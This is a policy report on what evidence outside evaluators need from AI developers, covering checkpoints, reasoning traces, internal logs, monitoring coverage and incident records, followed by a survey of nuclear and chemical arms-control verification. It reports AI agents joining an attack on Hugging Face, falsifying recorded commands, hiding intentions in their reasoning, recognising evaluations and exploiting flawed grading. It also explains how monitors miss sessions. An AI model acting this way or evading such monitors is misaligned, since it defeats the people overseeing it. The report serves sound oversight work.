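Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. Figures from a few models cannot support a claim that strong, and Apollo would benefit from deeper access. But most of its recommendations can be justified by the weaker claim that evaluators cannot correct for evaluation awareness if they cannot measure how much it changed a result. Apollo's minimum is well above AL1 and includes further training of the model and access to its internal activity. Where a company suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside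 evaluators should be able to do the same.

### Training checkpoints

Checkpoints help because a model may show a bad tendency halfway through training and hide it by the end. It might at first write openly in its reasoning about deceiving its developers, and later learn to phrase the same thoughts innocuously or leave them out. Someone who tests only the finished version could miss this. A model's reasoning can change a lot during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the share of o3's reasoning that mentioned being in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training.

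An evaluator needs some of the training tasks as well as the checkpoints to find out what caused such a rise. Some tasks reward a model for exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. Anthropic reviews its training tasks for such problems, but reports that it has not measured how well the review works and that some bad tasks got through.

Evaluators can't learn from checkpoints what agents did inside the company, and their tests may still be too weak. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a checkpoint known as "Hacker-Opus", even though it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

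Providing this access need not burden developers much. They can offer checkpoints through an API while training continues, so the tests do not delay a release. At first, they could even run the evaluators' tests themselves. Training tasks are more commercially sensitive, but mainly when shared in bulk, and a random sample would reveal much less.

### Reasoning traces

A model's chain of thought can show why it acted as it did, which a list of its actions often leaves unclear. In METR's tests, monitors caught an average of 52 per cent of bad behaviour without the model's reasoning and 80 per cent with it.

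That advantage may be shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects the evidence from the autumn's models. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing down any reasoning, and it is better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning reveals. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, although it found only a slight increase in this kind of control in Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but said its reasoning was still legible and informative.

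One possible cause is a change in how developers build models. Media reports say that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets it do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Training can also teach a model to hide its intentions if the developer penalises what the model writes in its reasoning but not the underlying behaviour. This can happen by accident: according to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic found that a configuration error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes.

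Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report on five conditions that must all hold for a monitor to benefit from reading a chain of thought. They compared this proposal with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Current reporting by all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| The model has to reason in text to do complex tasks | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design | Partial |
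| People can read the text | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| The text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several tests of faithfulness | Partial |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes it | Partial |
| Reading the text adds something | The monitor's results with and without the reasoning | Full |

The third condition needs several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then invent a justification. To detect this, a researcher plants a hint that sways the answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. A model may also need to write text in order to think, even though what the text says has little to do with its thinking. To test for this, the researcher alters the text and checks whether performance drops, as it should if the model relies on what the text says.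 A model might also hide information in its exact choice of words. If the researcher paraphrases the reasoning without changing its meaning and the model does worse, the original wording carried information that a human reader could not see.

No company fully reports the first four items in Davies and Bearman's table. The table therefore supports a more modest conclusion than their claim that full reporting is feasible because at least one developer has reported on every item. Most of the published results also come from developers' private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw reasoning. If a guaranteed minimum could include only one of the five disclosures, it should be access to the raw reasoning, because evaluators could use it to check much of the rest.

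Developers have reason to be cautious about sharing a model's reasoning, because a competitor could train its own models on leaked reasoning, and because reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore limit access to governments, embedded evaluators and other vetted outsiders. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share details of a model's design with evaluators when these are highly relevant to risk, but it warns of leaks.

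Publishing bad news may not change much, either. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan have suggested a stricter rule, under which a developer that moves away from written reasoning would have to show that its models remain as easy to monitor. Without a rule like this, a guarantee of access to reasoning traces could end up covering very little text.

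### Logs of internal use

Logs are the most direct record of what a company's agents did. They can show that an agent accessed a system it should not have, or that nobody was monitoring it at the time. But logs can also be incomplete or false. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack had gaps because software environments had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed, the agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from the real ones.

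Reading logs takes a lot of resources, as the investigators at OpenAI found. It also exposes commercial methods, personal data and details of security systems that would be useful to an attacker.

Regular disclosures about internal use would be less burdensome. In a separate paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a developer would report how long its agents usually work without human direction (minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews. The public could get a summary while regulators or evaluators received the details in confidence. If the developer reported that agents often worked alone for days, an evaluator would know which logs to request to check this.

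### Incident records

Incident files show how safeguards worked when something went wrong. An evaluator can see who noticed the problem, how long it took, and whether the company fixed the cause. This is hard to learn from a written policy.

A company can only report incidents it notices, and Anthropic's own cyber incidents initially went undetected. Other incidents go unreported because software filters discard some alerts before anyone reads them. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic sometimes changes these filters without checking whether they now miss more. A guaranteed minimum that includes incident reports should therefore also include the discarded alerts, or at least a sample of them.

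Opening these records creates a legal risk for the developer. After a breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over the report its security consultants had written. An AI company that shares candid files with evaluators might later have them used against it, which gives it a reason to write less down.

### Staff testimony

Evaluators can compare staff accounts with management's documents, which may show that everyone ignores a rule or that the official diagram leaves out a system. Employees can also give evaluators forecasts that they couldn't get from records. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking alignment researchers whether they expect today's techniques to still work in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready.

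Evaluators still need to check what employees say against records. Employees may also choose their words carefully when an evaluator is present, or move the conversation where she can't observe it. Interviews take up staff time, but developers may worry more about losing control over what employees disclose, including concerns they have never raised with management. Such disclosures are also much of the value of interviews, so a guarantee would have to let evaluators choose whom to interview. Legal protection for employees who speak up without permission is a further safeguard.

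### Compute and power data

Records of computing power help show whether the company has left something out, and electricity readings provide a rough check on those records. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-3 auditor to rely on a full account of computing to rule out undisclosed training runs.

Auditors can learn little from this evidence about what a model did or why, and it would not show small actions such as Agent 17's. The accounting is also difficult, and at lower assurance levels auditors would probably have to trust the company's figures. METR found that developers differ in how carefully they track their internal use of computing.

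A simpler figure might be useful sooner. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what share of the computing power they use to run models internally goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research. A rising share could be an early sign that the company is automating its research. Competitors who saw the figure might speed up their own programmes, so the paper suggests publishing only a rough or adjusted version and giving evaluators the exact one in confidence.

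### Testing one claim

A high coverage figure is not enough to establish a developer's claim that "all consequential internal agent activity is monitored". OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agent traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues use the case to show that high coverage in one category can leave a serious gap in another. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to such tests when they involve sufficiently capable models.

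Some invented numbers show how much room a small percentage leaves. If a company's agents run 10 million sessions a month and its monitors miss 0.1 per cent, they miss 10,000 sessions. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so at one session per agent the gap would have room for 14 such attacks. The figure that would test the claim is

coverage = monitored consequential sessions / all consequential sessions

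The company could truthfully report that its monitors covered 99.9 per cent of all sessions even if the 10,000 they missed included every consequential one.

The evaluator would first read the company's written rules to learn how they define "consequential" and "monitored". Companies often use monitors that use little compute for most activity and stronger ones where they expect more risk. "Monitored" could mean that a simple filter scanned the session, a capable model read it, or a person would review any alarm in time to act.

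She would then need a record of every session, kept outside the monitoring system, such as the log of the software that launches agents. Comparing this record with the monitor's list would show which sessions the monitor missed. At Anthropic, METR found that monitoring did not cover agents running outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed the work of subagents (agents that other agents start). If that activity never reached the monitor, the monitor's list could not have revealed the gap.

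Live tests would show whether the monitoring system works as the company describes. An outside evaluator could start harmless agents in different ways, including as subagents, and check whether each one appears in the monitor. She could also try to make an agent evade the monitor. Interviews and computing records might reveal a cluster missing from the launch log, and incident files would show whether past problems had occurred in areas that the monitor did not cover.

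Tests of the released model and its checkpoints would do very little to help an outside reviewer check a company's claim that it monitors everything. Reasoning traces would help her judge whether a monitor recognises bad behaviour, but that is a different claim, because a company can monitor everything and still do it badly.

A guaranteed minimum could include model tests, interviews, reasoning traces and incident reports, but without the independent record of sessions it would be impossible to confirm that the monitors covered everything the agents did. Live tests could disprove that claim by finding one unmonitored agent, but no number of successful tests could prove it without a complete list of the agents' activity. The monitor's own file on Agent 17, for example, might have stopped at 02:14 without showing that the agent carried on working.

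### A small minimum or a deep one?

A small minimum would be something like AL1 or AAL-1. Evaluators could start on it now, and the estimated cost is modest for companies that spend billions on computing. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that invites scrutiny currently takes on legal and reputational risks that its competitors avoid by not volunteering. A minimum that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. There are also few qualified evaluators, so a demanding rule might leave some companies waiting for an assessor.

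But a small minimum would rely heavily on model tests just as models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. An auditor at AAL-1 cannot detect intentional concealment, yet a company could advertise that it had passed the audit. Developers that now offer more than the minimum might also cut back to it.

A minimum that required deep access would fix much of this if companies accepted it. But AAL-3 may not be feasible yet, and, as with METR's joint assessment, the companies with the worst results would be the most likely to stay away. The public could then learn a lot about the few companies that took part without learning anything about the others.

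The choice is less stark if the rule can vary between companies. Brundage and colleagues ask more of the most advanced companies than of others. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. This would give even a modest rule some force.

A minimum could also require every developer to keep whatever a serious investigation might need, including checkpoints, raw reasoning, discarded alerts and the independent log of agent sessions. Evaluators would normally see only a sample, but would be entitled to more after a serious incident, a large jump in capability or the failure of a safety control. Developers would have to pay for storage and accept the legal risk of holding the files, but would reveal few secrets unless one of these events occurred. Nobody has tried this combination, so it is unclear whether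 reluctant developers would find it easier to accept.

It would also depend on outsiders learning that something had happened. Many of these triggers would be visible only inside the company, which could fail to notice one or decide that it did not count. An evaluator who regularly reads a random sample of the logs would have some chance of noticing one herself.

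## How did nuclear and arms control treaties guarantee access to evidence?

For six decades, nuclear inspectors have checked the claims of governments that know far more about their own facilities than any visitor can. Governments that wanted these checks wrote access into treaties and agreements, which specify where inspectors may go, how much notice they must give and which instruments they may leave behind. Some of these arrangements have lasted for decades, while others ended on a date fixed in advance or when a government refused to continue.

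### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA's 1965 safeguards system, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), starts from the fact that the technology for peaceful nuclear energy is closely linked to the technology for making weapons material. Machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors learn little from seeing that the machines exist and have to find out where the material goes.

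The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for these agreements and opens with the state's undertaking to accept safeguards. A tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, quotes the objective of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection.

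The state starts by declaring the design of each facility and the nuclear material in it. It then reports every change, and inspectors check the books against their own measurements. The basic sum is the one a shopkeeper does at stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg. If inspectors measure 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for, which may be due to theft or measurement error. Measurement errors tend to be larger at plants that handle more material. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% is 8 kg, which could be enough for a bomb.

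The IAEA calls this amount a *significant quantity*, meaning roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It also sets a *timeliness goal* for each kind of material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
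| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Together the two numbers determine how much inspectors check and how often. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, explains that the quantity goal sets how much inspectors must check to conclude that a state has not diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year (FDD 2017). The timeliness goal governs the visits in between, which are meant to catch an abrupt diversion. An inspector who checked separated plutonium only once a year might discover a loss long after the state had built a weapon. Spent fuel allows more time between checks because the state would first have to extract the plutonium. The IAEA's regular visits to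 Iran's Bushehr power plant, for example, are quarterly.

These are planning goals, so the actual schedule varies. The IAEA can inspect less often where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material.

Inspectors seal containers and install cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again on every visit, which would take far longer. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the footage has no gaps, the last measurement still holds. Inspectors call this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*, and once they lose it they have to measure again, if that is still possible.

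In ordinary safeguards, the IAEA holds its inspectors' findings. It keeps commercial and technical details confidential and reports its conclusions to a board of 35 member states. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in a year, at over 1,400 facilities. But the state still controls entry to its facilities, and it can leave the NPT with three months' notice.

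### Iraq, North Korea and the undeclared sites

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities through the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had also been running a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting. The inspectors had checked the declared material there but had no routine right to enter the other buildings.

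The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on the material and activities that states declared. The agency could make some improvements under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a second agreement that each state can choose to sign.

The Additional Protocol requires states to declare more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium). It also gives inspectors *complementary access* to places where the state has declared no nuclear material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They may wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, because removing every particle a centrifuge leaves behind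 is much harder than moving the centrifuge, which a state can do in a day.

North Korea's case began with such analysis. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA samples suggested several operations over several years. The United States then showed the agency satellite pictures of two apparent waste sites that North Korea had not declared. The waste there could have helped to settle whether there had been one operation or several.

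In February 1993, the IAEA asked North Korea for a *special inspection*, a visit to places outside the routine system. North Korea refused, calling the sites military, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The agency's agreements already gave it the legal right to go in, but it had no means of entering against the government's will.

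In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors select and set aside rods for later measurement. Measuring the rods could have revealed the reactor's operating history. After workers mixed them up, the IAEA concluded that it could no longer reconstruct that history with enough confidence.

A deal with the United States later that year froze the plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring. North Korea ended the monitoring in December 2002 by removing the seals, disabling the cameras and expelling the inspectors. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a shutdown, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

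### Iran, where the cameras ran but nobody could watch

In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran also accepted far more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. IAEA cameras covered workshops that made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. Monitoring these workshops mattered because a state would need centrifuges before it could run a secret enrichment plant.

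The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to drop its commitments a year later. According to the IAEA's February 2021 report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a new Iranian law aimed at getting sanctions lifted would end all the additional monitoring on 23 February. This included monitoring under the Additional Protocol, which Iran had been applying without ratifying it. Grossi warned that the agency might never recover the knowledge it needed to resume its role.

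He flew to Tehran and, two days before the deadline, reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" with Iran lasting up to three months, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA. The two sides put the details in an annex that they did not make public, according to the Arms Control Association, a US nonprofit. The cameras and other instruments would keep recording, but the recordings would stay in Iran. The agency would receive them if Iran returned to its commitments under the nuclear deal.

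According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Extend Inspections of Nuclear Sites*, Iran's atomic energy organisation threatened to erase everything if the sanctions were still in place in May.

#### How the arrangement wore away

The understanding expired on 24 May 2021 with the sanctions still in place. Grossi and Iran's nuclear chief agreed to one more month. Four days later Iran wrote that it had not extended the understanding but had decided to keep the data for up to a month. According to the IAEA's September 2021 report, Grossi wrote to ask what would happen after 24 June and received no reply, and the agency heard only informally that its equipment was still running.

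After an incident on 23 June at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there. The agency asked in July and again in August to see them. Its inspectors examined them on 4 September and found one destroyed, another badly damaged and two apparently intact. They recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without looking at the contents. The recording unit and storage medium of the destroyed camera were missing.

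The rest of the equipment needed regular servicing. Under IAEA practice, monitoring equipment that does not regularly send data to Vienna must be serviced at least every three months. That limit passed around 24 August, and Iran had not let anyone in. Iran could therefore have caused evidence to be lost without touching a camera, by denying access until the memory cards filled.

A new agreement on 12 September allowed inspectors to service the equipment and replace the cards. According to the IAEA, Iran would keep the old cards under the seals of both the agency and Iran's atomic energy organisation. Neither side could then break the seals without the other noticing, but the cards were still in Iranian buildings. Murphy (2021) reported that the deal, reached on the eve of an IAEA board meeting, persuaded Western powers not to seek a resolution criticising Iran. Two weeks later the IAEA said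 that Iran was refusing access to the Karaj workshop, contrary to the deal. Iran did not let the agency install new cameras there until December.

The arrangement worked reasonably well during the first half of 2022. Iran allowed servicing every three months and let the agency put cameras in new workshops at Isfahan and Natanz, but it would not release any footage. Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data* quotes an Iranian envoy saying that the recordings would stay in Iran until the nuclear deal was back in force.

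#### What the agency lost

On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove all the equipment installed for the nuclear deal. Over the next few days, inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter and sealed them in storage on site. Around 40 cameras that the agency used under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement stayed up, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The monitoring that remained, for the moment, had a firmer legal basis than the voluntary monitoring Iran ended.

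In June 2022, the IAEA reported that it might still be able to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent if the old recordings stayed sealed and the cameras returned within three to four weeks. It had already given up on a full record of centrifuge parts, because data from Karaj were missing and it could not be certain that the workshop had been idle before the new cameras arrived.

The cameras were not reinstalled in time. By September, more than 12 weeks after their removal, the IAEA was saying that the gap in monitoring would take much longer to repair. It would need extra inspections and all of Iran's production records, and would have to check whether the stored recordings were complete and accurate. Even if this went well, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming that the declared stocks of centrifuges and heavy water matched the situation before February 2021.

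The IAEA reported in September 2025 that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could no longer restore it. Even if inspectors one day count every centrifuge Iran shows them, without the production record they would have little basis for saying how many it has not shown them.

In February 2021, the alternative to this arrangement was to have no recordings at all. If diplomats had revived the nuclear deal within a few months, the IAEA might have been able to fill most of the gap. The arrangement's weakness was that Iran held the only copy of the recordings and could use it as a bargaining chip. A second copy in Vienna would have preserved at least the recordings made up to June 2022, but Iran would probably not have agreed to one because it would have lost that leverage.

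#### The position in 2026

The loss later extended from centrifuges to uranium. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA. On 20 November the agency's board adopted a resolution requesting regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and the inspections stopped again.

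By June 2026, inspectors had returned only to Bushehr. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 declared facilities in Iran, including one whose precise location the agency does not know. The agency cannot verify the size or whereabouts of the uranium stockpile, which it last estimated at 9,874.9 kg. That included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which would contain up to about 265 kg of uranium-235. This is more than ten significant quantities, at 25 kg of uranium-235 each. The agency aims to check such material monthly.

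The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran replied in February that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The attacks explain why inspectors left, and Iran has an obvious reason to worry about revealing where its material is, but the attacks are a weaker explanation for why inspectors could not return to undamaged sites. In September 2026, the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, cited the agency as seeing no technical obstacle to a return.

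That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors also visited Bushehr again, but no other facility. In November Grossi proposed that they return step by step. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

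Without access to a site, the IAEA can still use commercial satellite images. In early 2026, these showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency could not find out what the vehicles carried.

### Evidence that a rival collects for itself

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to verify compliance from the start, because neither would have accepted foreign inspectors at its missile bases in 1972. In that year's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they agreed that each would check the other's compliance using its own *national technical means*, chiefly satellites, radars and listening posts. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them.

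Under this arrangement, the country doing the checking took the pictures and kept them. The other side could block this evidence only by steps such as blinding a satellite or hiding its missiles, either of which would itself have been a violation. But satellite pictures could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone or what was inside a factory. Other countries also had to take the superpowers' word for what the pictures showed, since neither was required to publish them.

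Later treaties made the satellites more useful. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For at most three years, it also let the United States ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for larger mobile missiles. The Soviets had six hours to comply and had to leave the roofs open for twelve hours, so that an American satellite could check that the shelters held only the larger, permitted missiles.

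Missile tests provided another kind of evidence, because a missile in flight radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its engineers. A rival who records this *telemetry* can work out how heavy a payload the missile carries, unless the signals are encrypted. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and the American and Soviet governments argued about which encryption this covered. The 1991 START treaty ended this dispute by banning encryption with few exceptions. It also required each side to hand over recordings of the telemetry from its tests and the information needed to interpret them.

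The next treaty, New START, reduced the sharing of test data to at most five launches a year, and the testing side chose which ones. The two governments presumably needed the data less, since New START did not limit payloads. But a state that selects its own launches can withhold data from its most interesting test.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet Union from making the SS-20 missile but let it keep making the SS-25, which had a similar first stage. The Soviet Union assembled both at a plant in Votkinsk, and satellite images could not show which of the two was inside a closed canister leaving the plant.

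The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live at the plant and watch its gate around the clock. They could measure and weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and look inside some canisters. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Neither side's inspectors had the right to roam the factories. If every large object has to leave through a watched gate, inspectors can count what comes out without learning how it was made.

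The Americans also installed an X-ray scanner to examine the missile canisters. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the scanner should operate, Soviet officials moved several missiles out without letting the inspectors scan them. The inspectors wanted proof that the missiles were not SS-20s, while the Soviets worried that the images would reveal more than that. The governments resolved the dispute within weeks, and the monitoring continued.

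Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001, because the treaty provided for only 13 years of them, but its ban on the missiles had no end date. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, no inspections remained that could settle the matter, and the United States relied on intelligence that it mostly kept secret. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officials. The United States stayed away, arguing that looking at a canister would not show how far the missile could fly. It left the treaty that August.

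### New START's eighteen inspections

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year and notified each other when these moved. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifying number.

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year to test these lists. Ten could take place at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones, such as storage sites. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to inspect. The hosts covered the warheads to hide their design but left them countable. Inspectors saw only a small sample, but a country that had understated the numbers on many missiles would have risked exposure at every visit.

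Both governments held copies of all declarations, notifications and inspection reports. The public saw mostly totals, such as the US State Department's count of 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

Access under New START ended in stages. In March 2020, the United States and Russia paused inspections because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in America. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty allowed withdrawal but had no provision for this kind of suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. In response, the United States stopped sending Russia most of its own data.

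New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its ban on interfering with national technical means expired with it. By then, inspectors had not visited a base for nearly six years. Each country can still watch the other by satellite, but it no longer has the treaty's lists to compare with the pictures.

### A network that shares its data

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, no single government has sole custody of the most important evidence. The treaty's planned monitoring network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world. The network detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, and very low-pitched sound, radioactive particles and gases in the air. Most of the stations are already operating.

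The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna run by the treaty's preparatory commission. Every state that has signed the treaty can get both the raw data and the centre's analysis. The centre does not formally accuse anyone of a test, so governments have to draw their own conclusions. Small countries can use the same measurements as large ones to do this. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea has never signed the treaty.

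Host countries still operate the stations on their own territory. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped transmitting. Russia's foreign ministry said that sending the data was voluntary. At least two stations later resumed transmitting and began sending the missing measurements. Having so many stations helps mainly because Russia could cut off data from its own stations but not from those in neighbouring countries.

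The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, and Russia has revoked its ratification. The treaty's monitoring network may detect a suspicious explosion, but until all nine countries ratify, no one can demand an on-site inspection to find out what caused it.

### Inspecting a chemical plant without taking its secrets

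The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers private industry as well as armies because factories use some of the same chemicals to make pesticides and medicines. Inspectors employed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, and also visit ordinary chemical plants. The OPCW holds their reports under confidentiality rules, and the inspected state receives a copy.

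A member can also request a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, so a government cannot block it with only a few allies on the council. The inspectors give 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and the host must provide access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

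Few governments would have accepted such inspections without some protection for unrelated secrets. The convention therefore allows *managed access*, in which the two sides negotiate how the inspection will be carried out. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of entering them all. Inspectors may take samples and have them tested only for chemicals covered by the convention. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the concern in another way.

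In a hypothetical case, a factory makes a new medicine in a sealed hall, and inspectors suspect it of making a nerve agent. The owner does not want them to see the production line, so the host government covers the control panels and offers samples from the waste pipe instead. A test that finds no trace of a nerve agent or its breakdown products would answer much of the inspectors' question without revealing the recipe. If the host also refused the samples, the inspectors would report the refusal, and other governments could draw their own conclusions. The IAEA's Additional Protocol contains a similar rule.

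No state requested a challenge inspection in more than 25 years, so the procedure has been used only in exercises. Governments may have feared embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, or a retaliatory request. Some diplomats think the possibility of an inspection deters cheating, but the absence of requests is poor evidence for that.

Syria shows how a member can obstruct the OPCW without leaving the convention. It joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which international teams removed and destroyed. OPCW experts then found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration and spent years asking about them. From 2021 Syria delayed the experts' work by refusing one of them a visa. The obstruction ended only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let the OPCW search for what it had left undeclared.

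### Instruments that both sides can trust

Covers and locked rooms do not help when the secret is inside the object that inspectors need to check. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, an inspector has to know that a container holds a real warhead and not scrap metal. She could check with a radiation detector, but its detailed readings would also reveal a lot about the warhead's design.

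An *information barrier* is a device that takes a full measurement but shows only a yes-or-no answer. For example, it might check whether an object contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium, then show a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems in the Trilateral Initiative. Britain and Norway later built and tested a simpler one together.

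The hard part is deciding who should make the device. The host could build in a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the box, and the inspector could build a device that secretly records the readings. The host also can't let the inspector take the device home afterwards to examine it, because its memory might contain the secrets it was supposed to hide.

A partial solution is to build several identical copies of the measuring device from simple parts. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle. If the host had tampered with half of the copies, she would have about an even chance of taking home one of those. Dismantling the second copy gives her evidence about the one used for the measurement, which she isn't allowed to open, although she might still miss a clever modification.

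In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method in which the detector never records the secret in the first place. The inspector compares a warhead with a *template*, another warhead that both sides accept as genuine. She shines neutrons through each object onto a set of detectors that count how many get through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a count that complements the one he expects:

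preloaded count + measured count = agreed total

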